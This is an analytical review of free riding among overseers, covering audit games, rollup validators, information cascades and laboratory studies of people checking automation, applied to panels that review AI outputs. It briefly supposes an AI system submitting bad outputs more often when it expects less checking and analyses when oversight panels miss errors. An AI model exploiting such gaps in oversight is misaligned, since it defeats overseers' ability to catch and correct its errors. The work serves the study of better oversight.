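Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two congressional committees that oversee one agency. Only the agency knows how much of a project's cost is unavoidable. Either committee can pay C for an audit that uncovers the truth with probability π, and both committees learn what any audit uncovers. They decide simultaneously whether to audit, so neither can wait for the other's result. Because they want the same thing from the agency, any shortfall in oversight comes from there being two committees, not from a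 conflict between them.

Suppose that learning the truth is worth 10 units to each committee. The first audit is worth 10π to each. The second helps only if the first fails, so it is worth 10π(1 − π). With π = 0.8 and C = 9, a single audit would bring the two committees 16 units together, but each would get only 8, which is less than C, so neither audits. Gailmard adds a private benefit for the committee that does the work, such as favourable press coverage. If that were worth 1.5 units, one committee would audit.

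Better audits can reduce the committees' chance of learning the truth. Suppose an audit costs C = 2.3. When each audit succeeds with probability π = 0.6, a second audit is worth 2.4 to the committee that conducts it, so both audit and they learn the truth 84% of the time. At π = 0.65, the second audit is worth only 2.275, which is less than it costs, so one committee drops out and the chance of learning the truth falls to 65%. Their combined gain, after costs, drops from 12.2 units to 10.7. Gailmard shows that this can happen only when audits succeed more than half the time, because below that point better audits never reduce the number that the committees conduct. A panel that received a slightly better checking tool could likewise miss more errors.

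The leak is not necessarily harmful, however. If each committee at π = 0.65 learned only what its own audit found, both would audit, because each would gain 6.5 for a cost of 2.3. Their combined net gain would be 8.4 units, if a committee's gain depends only on what it knows itself. Sharing the findings halves the number of audits and still leaves the committees better off. But the committees share the discovery itself, which carries much more information than a bare approval.

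### When someone chooses whether to cheat

In the models so far, the share of bad outputs is fixed. But an attacker, or an AI system trying to get something past its overseers, would submit bad outputs more often when it expected less checking. Blockchain researchers call the overseers' side of this problem the *verifier's dilemma*, after work by Luu and colleagues (2015). Checking takes effort and seems pointless as long as nobody cheats.

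*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses free riding in rollups, services that process blockchain transactions in bulk away from the main chain and post the results there. An asserter puts down a deposit R and posts a claim about the result. Validators can recompute the result at a cost C and challenge the claim if it is false. One successful challenge is enough to block it, and the deposit goes to a validator who exposes the false claim. If a false claim gets through, the asserter gains U and the validator loses L. With one validator, the payoffs are as follows.

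| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker R − C, asserter −R | Checker −C, asserter 0 |
| Checker doesn't check | Checker −L, asserter U | Both 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the checker always checked, the asserter would never cheat, and then checking would be a waste. If she never checked, the asserter would always cheat, and then she ought to check. In equilibrium both must be unpredictable, each acting often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let the asserter cheat with probability π. The checker is indifferent when πR − C = −πL, which gives

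π = C/(R + L).

If she checks with probability α, the asserter is indifferent when (1 − α)U = αR, which gives

α = U/(R + U).

The system fails when a false claim meets no check. The probability of that is π(1 − α), or

CR/((R + L)(R + U)).

A larger reward for catching cheats makes the checker check less often. The reward comes out of the asserter's deposit, so a larger one gives the asserter more to lose, which deters cheating and reduces the need for checking. The checker checks more often when the prize U is more valuable.

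With n checkers, a false claim gets through only if none of them checks. The asserter is indifferent when (1 − α)^n × U = [1 − (1 − α)^n] × R, so

(1 − α)^n = R/(R + U) and α = 1 − (R/(R + U))^(1/n).

The left-hand equation gives the chance that everyone misses a false claim, and its right side doesn't contain n. When the panel grows, each checker checks less, by exactly enough to keep the panel's detection rate the same. But false claims have to be more common for checking to remain worthwhile, because the checkers who expose one split the reward, and an idle checker can hope that someone else will protect her deposit.

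Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with C = 1, R = 1 million, L = 100,000 and U = 1 billion. With one checker, who checks 99.9% of the time, the asserter cheats about 0.9 times in a million and the system fails 0.9 times in a billion. With 12 checkers, each checks about 44% of the time. The paper gives a failure probability of 3.445 in a million for this case, but that is the probability that the asserter cheats and somebody catches it. By the paper's own formula, the system fails when the claim is false and all 12 checkers are idle, and all 12 are idle about once in a thousand times. The paper also gives two different rates of cheating, 3.4 and 5.3 in a million. The lower rate closely matches a rule that fines idle checkers the full 100,000 when a colleague exposes a false claim, and the higher rate closely matches a rule with no such fine. The system therefore fails between 3.4 and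 5.2 times in a billion, four to six times as often as with one checker.

The 12 checkers also do more work, carrying out a total of 5.3 checks per claim compared with one for the lone checker, but they catch the same share of false claims. In the earlier example, where errors were accidental, the total amount of checking fell as the panel grew. The results differ because an attacker who sees a weak panel cheats more, which prompts the checkers to check more, while a model that makes accidental errors does not change its error rate in response to how much it is checked.

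A second checker is still useful as a backup. If a lone checker goes offline without warning, every false claim succeeds. If two of the 12 checkers go offline, the chance that the remaining ten miss a false claim rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 316. Volunteers are a less dependable backup. Mamageishvili and Felten consider an outside watcher who has no deposit at stake and would collect R + L for exposing a false claim that the one official checker missed. Her expected reward is π(1 − α)(R + L) = (1 − α)C, which is less than the cost of checking, so she never checks.

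These checkers act simultaneously. Mamageishvili and Felten also sketch a version in which validators can see the challenges made so far, but don't solve it. A validator posts nothing if she finds that a claim is true or if she hasn't checked it. Validators who see no challenges may be tempted to stay silent too, although each risks losing her stake if somebody posts a challenge at the last moment. The designer can make constant checking worthwhile by planting false claims more often than C/(R + L), but must pay for the ones that checkers catch.

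### Voting in turn when nobody can see the effort

In the opening example, the second overseer saw an approval and knew that the first had checked the output. If the second sees only the approval, the game has three equilibria. In one, the first overseer does all the checking. In another, the first approves everything unread and leaves the second to check. In the third, the first checks half the time and the second checks 47% of the approved outputs, and together they catch 62.5% of the bad ones. Two overseers who can't see each other's verdicts catch 60.9%, so seeing a bare approval makes very little difference when both overseers know how easily it could have been given without a check.

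Showing effort has a larger effect. Suppose each overseer can see whether the earlier ones really checked. The last overseer will check if nobody else has, because her check is then worth 1.6. Everyone before her can predict this and skips. The panel therefore always carries out exactly one check and catches 80% of bad outputs. In this example, visible work prevents the confusion that harms a blind panel so much, provided the record of the work is hard to fake, but the whole burden falls on the last overseer.

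### Information cascades

In cascade models, each person cares only whether her own choice is right, so these models lack the shared loss that drives free riding in the panels above. In the classic models, each person also receives her evidence without effort, so any errors don't come from shirking.

Banerjee (1992) illustrated the idea with an example about two restaurants, which Vives (2009) retells in *Information and Learning in Markets*. A hundred people must choose between restaurants A and B, and all start out believing that A is better with probability 0.51. Ninety-nine of them then receive a private tip in favour of B, and one receives a tip in favour of A. If the person with the tip for A chooses first, she goes to A. The second person can infer her tip, which cancels his own, so he follows the initial odds and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either tip, so the third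 person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together point overwhelmingly to B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a similar model in the same year. Applied to overseers, it starts with an output that has an even chance of being good, and each overseer receives a signal that takes no effort to get and is right two times in three. The first overseer gives the verdict her signal supports, so the second can infer her signal from her verdict. If his own signal agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the odds that the output is good are even again, and he tosses a coin.

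Suppose the first two overseers both approve. The first approval makes the odds 2 to 1 that the output is good. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second overseer approves with probability 5/6 if the output is good and 2/3 if it is bad, so her approval multiplies the odds by 5/4. The third overseer therefore faces odds of 2.5 to 1 before using her own signal. A contrary signal would only reduce them to 1.25 to 1, so she approves whatever her signal is. Everyone after her reasons the same way, which produces a cascade. A cascade starts after the first two verdicts 78% of the time, and within four verdicts 95% of the time.

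The cascade is right with probability 5/7, or 71%, however many overseers follow, which is only slightly better than the 67% for one overseer working alone. A majority vote of nine overseers with equally accurate signals who couldn't see each other's verdicts would be right 86% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one more independent signal that contradicts the approvals, the odds drop to 1.25 to 1, and the next overseer's own signal matters again. This fragility depends on everyone knowing that the later approvals add no information. An overseer who mistook ten approvals for ten independent checks would put the odds at 1,024 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which people make this mistake and grow more certain of a wrong answer as more people decide.

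The order of speaking matters too. If the first overseer is even slightly more accurate than the rest, the second always votes with her, and the panel's accuracy falls from 71% to just over 67%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention courts, including the ancient Sanhedrin and some US Navy courts, that guard against this by having junior judges vote first.

### When each signal has a price

If collecting a signal takes any effort, only the first overseer collects one, because a second signal could never justify departing from the first verdict, as the opening section explained. Accuracy then falls from 71% to 67%. Later overseers now collect no evidence, whereas they had it and set it aside when signals took no effort.

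Copying can even leave overseers less accurate than if each had worked alone. Suppose the record misreports the first verdict one time in 20, in the same way to all readers. Anyone who follows the record is right 65% of the time. Buying a signal would raise this to 67%, a gain too small to justify the purchase at most prices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people who copy are still better off than if they had to work alone, because they save the cost of investigating. The people who rely on their verdicts are no better off, because those verdicts are less accurate.

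A richer choice of investigations or verdicts can keep learning alive, but only under a demanding condition. In Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, people try to predict a number, and each decides how precise a signal to buy. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a simplified version. If public information has precision ρ, the expected squared error of a prediction is 1/ρ, and the first small addition to precision reduces it at a rate of 1/ρ². People stop buying when this falls to the marginal cost of the first bit of information, C′(0), and public precision gets stuck at

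ρ = 1/√C′(0).

In Burguet and Vives's model, further research can't raise the precision of public information above 10 if C′(0), the marginal cost of the first bit of research, is 0.01, or above 100 if it is 0.0001. Precision grows forever only if C′(0) is zero, a condition much like Martinelli's for large electorates. Burguet and Vives also find that when C′(0) is positive and the future matters enough, people collect less information than would be best for everyone, and that extra public information can do harm.

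In *Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018), investigating can take more effort for some people than for others, and it is worthwhile only if the result could change what the person does. When people choose among a few options, such as approve and reject, they eventually settle on the truth only if some investigation could overturn even the strongest consensus and, however low the limit on effort, some people could carry out that investigation within it. When any change in belief changes the best action, as when people can choose any probability, even a weak signal is enough, provided that some people can get it with almost no effort.

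This is a reason to ask overseers for probabilities instead of approvals, since a probability can record a small doubt. A ten-point scale helps less, because an overseer who is nearly certain gives the top score whether or not she has found a minor problem. Ali also applies the theorem to a market and finds that traders who can only buy, sell or do nothing still respond to weak evidence. They do so because the price moves with public opinion, and a panel of overseers has no such price.

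No form of verdict helps if every investigation has a minimum cost. Suppose a wrong verdict costs an overseer 20 units and even the cheapest check costs 1. Once she is more than 95% sure, she wouldn't run even a check that was certain to reveal the truth. The threshold in the opening example was lower, at 93.75%, because its check caught only 80% of bad outputs.

In *Social Learning with Costly Search*, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016) reach a similar conclusion for people who search among options at a private cost. Late movers almost always choose well if and only if some people's search costs come arbitrarily close to zero. With two options, late movers' error rate then falls to zero at a linear rate.

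Bikhchandani and colleagues take this as bad news, because gathering and processing information nearly always costs something. Language-model judges might come closer to the favourable case, since some can run a simple test for a tiny fraction of a cent. But the theorems describe infinite sequences. Suppose that checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 units in the opening example, where a check is worth 16 times the chance that the output is bad. Half of the overseers would check when that chance was 6.25%, 8% when it was 1%, and fewer than one in 100 when it was 0.1%. Learning would never stop completely, but it would become too slow to make much difference to a panel of seven.

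### Making earlier verdicts harder to see

Charging overseers to see earlier verdicts can improve the panel when their own signals are free. *Social learning with endogenous observation* (Song, 2016) studies the general case. In a simple example with the two-in-three signals, a correct verdict is worth 100 units to the overseer who gives it, and seeing all the earlier verdicts costs 15.

The second overseer gains nothing by looking, since one earlier verdict is no better than her own signal. Looking could raise the third overseer's accuracy from 67% to 74% and the fifth's to 79%, but neither gain is worth the 15 units that looking costs. The first six overseers therefore vote on their own signals, and their verdicts are independent. The seventh can combine those six verdicts with her own signal and be right 83% of the time, so she looks. Everyone after her can do at least as well, whereas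 they would be right only 71% of the time if looking were free. This improvement comes at the expense of the first six, who stay at 67%. If looking cost more than 33 units, nobody would do it.

*Herding with Costs to Observation* (Nei, 2019) finds that observation costs can make a herd either more or less likely to be right. An experiment in *Social learning through endogenous information acquisition* supported the prediction that a small observation cost improves decisions. A panel could get much the same benefit by having its first few members vote without seeing each other's verdicts, then showing those verdicts to later members. But if checking takes effort and the members share the loss, the first group will have the free-riding problem described at the start of this section.

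When people see only the most recent verdicts, imitation can make a unanimous run stronger evidence. In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), people choose between a safe option and a risky one after seeing how many of the last few people took the risk. Some know whether the risk is worthwhile, and some would take it regardless. The rest are uninformed and imitate only a unanimous run. A newcomer who sees five risky choices in a row can't tell how long the run has lasted. Imitators prolong runs, and a longer run is likely to include more people who knew the truth. If one person in five is informed, half would take the risk regardless, and the last five choices are visible, a unanimous run multiplies the odds in favour of the risky option by 2.5 when the uninformed don't imitate and by 7.2 when they always do.

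The model assumes that a fixed share of people know the truth without effort. If they had to work to learn it, a more trustworthy run of earlier verdicts would also give them less reason to do so.

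## Laboratory experiments in which people must pay for information

These models are hard to test on working reviewers because nobody can see how carefully a reviewer looked. Experimental economists instead ask people to judge a hidden fact, such as which of two urns a computer has picked, and sell them clues at a fixed price. The number of clues a person buys directly measures her verification effort.

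### Traders who see what their neighbours bought

Halim, Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices*, put 192 students in Singapore into markets of eight traders. The computer picked one of two urns, the first with six black balls and four white, the second with four black and six white. An asset paid 10 units of experimental money if the computer had picked the first urn and nothing if it had picked the second. Everyone saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn. Each trader then had a minute to buy up to five more draws at 3 units each, after which the group traded the asset for three minutes.

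The markets differed in who else saw the draws a trader bought. In one arrangement, nobody else did. In another, traders formed a circle and shared with the neighbour on either side. In a third, everyone shared with everyone. In a fourth, two central traders shared with each other and with three outer traders each, and the outer traders had no other links. All eight traders decided how much to buy at the same time, so if linked traders bought less, it was because they expected to see other people's draws.

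| Who saw a trader's draws | Draws bought per trader | Draws bought per market | Markets whose draws pointed to the wrong urn | Average loss per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer | 1.62 | 13.0 | 24% | 4.85 |
| Linked traders, two of them central | 1.40 | 11.2 | 31% | 4.19 |
| Two neighbours | 0.91 | 7.3 | 31% | 2.73 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 4.2 | 40% | 1.56 |

With full sharing, traders bought a third as many draws as they did alone, and the share who bought none rose from 42% to 65%. Each trader was still better informed, seeing about four purchased draws instead of fewer than two, but the market as a whole had less information.

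Traders who shared everything also finished each round 3.3 units better off, exactly what each saved by buying 1.1 fewer draws. Trading in this market only moves money between the eight traders, so as a group they always lose what they spend on draws. Buying fewer draws would therefore leave them richer however useful the draws were. The result shows that sharing can save people from paying repeatedly for similar information, but it can't show that free riding is harmless, because nobody outside the market relied on the market price.

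Sharing made no measurable difference to whether the price pointed to the right urn, which is what matters to an outsider. Without links, the price was about 2 units away from the value implied by all the draws together. Full sharing more than halved that gap, but this was offset by there being fewer draws for the price to reflect. Luck may also have played a part. Even with only three draws, the worst case, a market should be misled about 35% of the time, so the 40% in the last row is higher than expected.

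In the market, the difficulty of combining traders' information offset the benefit of the extra checking, but this might not happen in a blind panel of overseers. Traders who can't see each other's draws can combine them only through the price, and this worked badly. Whoever runs a blind panel can simply count the verdicts.

The central traders did not behave like free riders, even though they could rely on four neighbours and the outer traders on only one. They bought about half a draw more than the outer traders when the two free draws agreed, and about the same amount when the free draws conflicted. Halim and colleagues suggest that the central traders bought more because they knew how many people would use what they found. If so, being watched by people who depend on the result can partly offset the temptation to free ride.

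### Whether buyers recover their money

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, traders who pay for research do exactly as well as those who don't, but in the Singapore markets they did worse. Each additional draw lowered a trader's net profit by 2.9 units, nearly the full price of the draw. Purchases declined slowly over the twelve rounds.

In *Experimental asset markets with endogenous choice of costly asymmetric information* (Huber, Angerer and Kirchler, 2010), traders chose among five levels of information, the lowest of which was free. Those who took the free level had the highest net returns. Those who chose middle levels did worst, even before subtracting what they had paid, presumably because they knew enough to trade boldly against people who knew more. With experience, traders increasingly chose either the highest level or the free one. Prices were less efficient when information cost more.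 Partly informed overseers on a panel probably wouldn't do worst in the same way, because an overseer who has checked half of an output doesn't lose money to a colleague who has checked all of it.

Both experiments used a market in which everyone could see the prices, but the reward for research may last longer if information spreads slowly. In *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2017) ran five sessions of 14 to 18 people who traded privately, with one randomly chosen partner at a time, for two rounds. Some traders received a free clue, which was nine balls from an urn in which two-thirds had the true colour. The others could bid for a clue at auction with an allowance of $2, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. After each trade, the partners saw each other's clues.

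Bids for information in the private market averaged $1.24 and did not collapse. In an earlier experiment by Shyam Sunder (1992), where everyone traded in one central market, the auction price of information fell to zero. Informed traders in the private market made $1.65 more from trading than uninformed ones, but there was no detectable difference after subtracting the auction price. This is close to what Grossman and Stiglitz would predict for a market whose prices reveal only part of what traders know. The contrast with Sunder suggests that the visibility of prices matters, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

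The theory behind the private market predicts the opposite of free riding, because a clue should be worth more to uninformed traders as more of the others become informed. Instead, people bid $1.32 on average when few others were informed and $1.08 when most were. The lower bids were sensible, since informed traders had a clear advantage only when they were scarce. In the version of the study published in 2024, Asparouhova and colleagues attributed the failed prediction to the limits of human reasoning. Two rounds of trading may also have been too few for the predicted effect, which needs a long horizon.

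### Buying in turn

Anderson and Holt (1997) designed the standard laboratory version of an information cascade. It follows the classic cascade models, with draws from an urn as the private signals and guesses about the urn as the verdicts. The draws are free, so the experiment can show whether people set their own evidence aside but not whether they stop collecting it.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small price for the private draw. Only the first person should have bought one, but later people also bought draws, though less often during a run of matching guesses. Kübler and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to find out why, and concluded that people follow only short chains of reasoning. A participant may understand what the previous person's guess implies, but she is much less sure what that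 person thought about the one before.

This suggests that people keep checking when a purely self-interested reasoner would stop, which looks like good news for panels whose members can see each other's verdicts. A much larger body of evidence, from experiments in which signals are free, is consistent with this. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 of these experiments and looked at situations in which people would have done better to follow earlier guesses that contradicted their own draw. People in those situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

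That figure exaggerates the problem. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the draws were from the balls that happened to come up, even though the experimenters had told participants the true odds. They recalculated the results with the true odds, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, and found that people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, rather than 44%, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid. The typical participant was still biased, going against her own draw only when it had at least a 61% chance of being wrong, although anything over 50% should have been enough.

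In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that people who obtained information discovered by others gave it too little weight compared with what they had discovered themselves. An overseer who has already checked an output may therefore be less inclined to herd than the cascade models assume, and her verdict would then be more informative to later overseers. But this bias affects how people use evidence they already have, so we can infer little from it about whether they would make the effort to get it.

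When people have to choose between the two kinds of evidence, the bias seems to reverse. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, had 128 people in Edinburgh guess in sequences of four and in pairs. Each person after the first could see either a fresh draw, which was free and right two times in three, or the guesses so far, but not both. A correct guess won £5 if the round counted for payment.

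In theory, the second and third people should take the draw and the fourth should look at the earlier guesses. Even two guesses are no more informative than one draw, because they may contradict each other. In second place 83% of people took the draw, but only 41% did in third place and 16% in fourth. Most people apparently counted two guesses as twice as much evidence as one draw. Looking was a slight mistake even in fourth place, because so many earlier players had copied someone or gone against their own evidence. Following the guesses was right 66.2% of the time, against 66.7% for a draw.

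The people in second place also took the draw more often when others would guess after them. In a pair, where they guessed last, 72% took it. With two more people to follow, 83% did, though their own chances were the same either way. Duffy and colleagues think that some of them may have wanted to leave better evidence for the others, or that the larger group simply made them think differently. The central traders in Singapore also gathered more evidence when more people would see the result.

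People copied eagerly in the Edinburgh experiment and bought information eagerly in Kübler and Weizsäcker's, but the results can be reconciled by considering which mistakes each experiment allowed. In Kübler and Weizsäcker's, nobody after the first person should have bought information, so any mistake about buying after that point was a purchase. The only possible mistake in the Edinburgh experiment was to copy, because a fresh draw was always at least as good as other people's guesses. *Social learning through endogenous information acquisition* gave people their private clue free and charged them to see earlier decisions. They paid to look too often, and their predictions often got worse after looking. Some of the excess buying in Kübler and Weizsäcker's experiment is therefore probably error, and a panel shouldn't count on it as a safeguard.

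People also differ in how they choose between private and social information. In *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had all participants make this choice at the same time. Most chose sensibly, but a sizeable minority consistently favoured their own evidence, and about as many consistently favoured other people's.

### Committees that buy before they vote

Committee members in these experiments decided privately whether to buy a clue and then voted, so the committees were blind panels, like those in the previous section's voting models.

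Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, varied the size of the committee and the price and reliability of clues. Everyone had to vote, the majority decided, and the computer reshuffled the committees before each of 25 rounds. When clues were always right, people behaved much as the theory predicts, and larger committees did worse. When clues were usually but not always right, people bought more clues than the theory predicts, and larger committees generally did better.

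The incentive to free ride is strong when clues are perfect. If a clue that is always right costs a tenth of what each member gains from a correct decision, someone deciding alone buys it and is never wrong. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, each member of a committee of three buys it 77% of the time, and the majority is right 96% of the time. In a committee of seven, those figures fall to 37% and 85%. Perfect clues also make the reasoning easy to follow, since a member of a committee of three who knows that both colleagues have bought the clue can see that her own vote won't matter. With unreliable clues, she would have to work out how often her colleagues will split, and many people may not try.

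Bhattacharya and colleagues instead attribute the excess buying to random errors, the expectation that others will make them too, and risk aversion. Public spirit is another possible explanation, but these purchases can't establish it. In Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues' *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, people who had to fix the amount of information in advance collected too much of it both alone and in groups. Generosity toward colleagues can't explain the excess among people deciding alone.

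*The curse of uninformed voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2016) compared committees of three and seven people, who could buy clues before voting. The larger committees bought more clues on average. If that average is per committee rather than per member, it is compatible with free riding, since seven people can buy more in total than three even when each buys less. Members bought clues more often when they had to vote than when they could abstain. Many voted without buying any clues even when they could abstain, and committees performed poorly under every arrangement.

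In *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2014) also used committees of three and seven, in Mexico City. Each member could buy a clue at her own randomly chosen price, and could abstain from voting. In theory, members with low prices should buy a clue and, under majority rule, the rest should abstain. Members bought fewer clues than predicted, and many without a clue voted anyway. They bought more clues under majority rule than under a rule that kept one option in place unless every vote cast was against it.

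Free riding doesn't explain this pattern well, because someone who relies on her colleagues has reason to abstain and leave the decision to them. Elbittar and colleagues suggest that the uninformed voters were following hunches about which option was right, although the odds were even and they had been told nothing that favoured either one. Their model fits the data best when about 40% of members have such hunches. On a panel of overseers, someone who skips the check because she trusts a colleague might do it if the colleague's verdict were hidden, but hiding it won't help with an overseer who thinks she can already tell that the output is good.

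Other committees have done better than the theory predicts. *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice* reports that voters were less ignorant than predicted and made better decisions as a result. They also responded to the price of information, which suggests that they weren't simply confused. Voters could ask to hold a vote instead of leaving the matter to an expert, and they bought more information when they had asked for the vote themselves.

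*Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) reports an experiment that compared people's interest in acquiring information before a group vote with their interest when deciding alone. When the information would have been useful to a person deciding alone, voting made it more attractive if members disagreed more at the start, and less attractive if they were likely to remain divided after seeing it. A member of a group doesn't control the decision, so information is worth more to her if it can persuade the others.

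### When buying less is better

Some of the clues that members did not buy in these experiments would have been wasted. In the committee of seven with perfect clues, members buy an average of 2.6 clues in equilibrium and still get 15% of decisions wrong, because sometimes too few of them buy. If one member bought a clue and the other six copied her vote, the committee would always be right and would pay for only one clue. Copying is then better than independent effort, provided the clue is perfect and somebody buys it.

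When clues are unreliable, a group may benefit from more purchases than its members will make. For example, six people might guess in turn, each able to buy clues that are right two times in three. If only the first buys a clue and the others copy her, all six are right 67% of the time. If the second also buys a clue and follows it, she gains nothing herself, but the third can then copy the first two if they agree and needs her own clue only if they disagree, which happens four times in nine. The third and everyone after her will then be right 74% of the time.

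The four later people together gain about 0.3 of a prize, which takes an average of 1.4 additional clues. The group is better off whenever a clue costs less than a sixth of the prize, and at that price the third person is willing to buy one when she needs it. Self-interest rules out only the second person's purchase. The extra clues that participants in Kübler and Weizsäcker's experiment bought, beyond what the theory predicts, could therefore have helped the others if bought early, but would probably have been wasted if bought late in a long run of matching guesses.

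The traders in Halim and colleagues' experiment could gain only at each other's expense, so as a group they lost whatever they spent on draws. An experiment that included outsiders who relied on the price would have to count the outsiders' losses as well as the traders' savings.

### What a purchased clue leaves out

The sums in these experiments are small. The Singapore students earned an average of S$24.40 for two hours, plus a S$2 show-up fee. In Edinburgh, a person in third place who looked at the guesses instead of taking a draw reduced her expected winnings by about a penny, because each round had only a one in twelve chance of counting. People may well be more careful when they could lose their job over a wrong verdict. They may also be more tempted to skip a check if it takes an afternoon instead of a single click.

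Unlike overseers, participants also know how reliable a clue is, and they find out the right answer at the end of each round or soon after, so they can learn whether buying clues pays. Many errors in AI output are discovered late or never, so an overseer who has stopped checking may go on believing that her colleagues catch everything.

Draws from an urn are independent, while overseers' errors are often correlated. The experiments therefore overstate the value of the checks that overseers skip when they free ride, at least when the overseers resemble one another.

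*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's behavior in these laboratories isn't due entirely to the artificial clues. It let voters delegate their votes to better-informed experts. The clues were free, so the study didn't test whether people would pay for them, but delegating a vote also leaves the judgment to someone else. In a conventional experiment with stated odds, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have. In a second experiment, they watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, without exact figures for anyone's accuracy. They again delegated very often, and groups did better when everyone voted.

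Even the dots take only a second to judge, and participants can't choose to study them for an hour. Participants also either buy a draw or don't, and they can't buy one carelessly. Experiments that sell draws therefore can't detect the kind of free riding in which an overseer skims a document and sincerely reports that she checked it.

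## Experiments in which two people check the same work

Psychologists have studied how a partner affects checking by comparing pairs of people who inspect the same material with people who inspect it alone. They look for *social loafing*, which is putting less effort into a task in a group than alone. Free riding is one possible cause, and another is that nobody can tell who contributed what. Having a partner can also raise effort, because people sometimes compete with a partner or work harder to make up for a weak one.

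### Watching a machine together

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early test in a simulated cockpit, which Skitka and three colleagues published in 2000. The 144 students flew alone or in pairs, making 48 crews of each size. An automated aid announced most of the events that required a response, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ detectably from students flying alone on either measure.

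If one student misses 1.85 events, two equally watchful students working independently should miss only about 0.6. An experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement, but it didn't. Loafing may not be the reason. Skitka didn't measure how often each student looked at the instruments, the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Teaching students about these two kinds of error helped more than adding a second student. Those who had this training followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, although they missed just as many unannounced events.

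Domeinski and colleagues (2007) at the Technische Universität Berlin later counted how often people checked an automated system. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, which involved three tasks at once. One was to monitor a system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and decided what to do about it. Participants could verify a diagnosis by opening two readings, and the software recorded every click. They made fewer of these checks when they believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system, but the researchers didn't compare a pair's combined checks with one person's.

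Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, compared people working alone with people working in pairs. The 36 participants each saw 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them (78%), while people with a partner checked 85 (59%). Partners couldn't see each other's checks and were told that only their joint result would count. Between them, they covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

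Two people who each checked 78% of the diagnoses at random would have covered about 137 between them. By this estimate, loafing removed roughly half of the gain a second person could have brought, and the experiment was too small to distinguish the remaining half from chance. The pairs' lead also shrank over time, as people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners gradually checked less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes.

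Participants received €15 or course credit however well they did, so they had no financial reason to check anything. People working alone still checked most diagnoses, which suggests that they were conscientious, a motive missing from the models in the earlier sections. That motive may explain why the pairs did better than those models would predict. In the worked example, two free riders caught fewer bad outputs than one overseer working alone, whereas the Berlin pairs at least matched a single person.

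### Individual feedback

People with partners checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. Some worked alone, some had a crewmate, and some had a crewmate and knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards. Those who had a crewmate but expected no feedback checked less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

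Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) used the same idea in two experiments and also scored each pair's combined performance. People who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, so their pairs had an advantage over one person.

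A 25% loss per person is usually too small to cancel out the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone found 80% of failures, two partners who each found 60% would together find 84% if their misses were independent. The partners would do no better than one person only if someone working alone found about 89% of failures or more. Otherwise, the partners must have tended to miss the same failures, or their advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

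The prospect of feedback meant that someone would know what each person had done, but it didn't make a missed failure more harmful or a check easier. This suggests that an organisation might reduce loafing without paying bonuses. However, such feedback is easier to give in a simulated plant, where software can count the checks, than in a review of a long document.

### Checking in turn

Hospitals and screening programmes often have a second person repeat a check, and they can either hide the first result from that person or show it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) that compared these arrangements in a simulated chemical plant. When the first checker's results were hidden, neither person loafed. When the results were visible and the first checker was highly reliable, the second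 made substantially fewer checks and found fewer defects than someone working alone. The second checkers didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than single people under both arrangements.

The finding that hidden results prevented loafing is hard to reconcile with the experiments on simultaneous monitoring, in which partners loafed even though they couldn't see each other's checks. Working in turn may make people feel more responsible than working simultaneously. Or the kind of task may matter, since people monitoring a machine that almost never fails get little reward for looking. No experiment described here compares the two arrangements on the same task.

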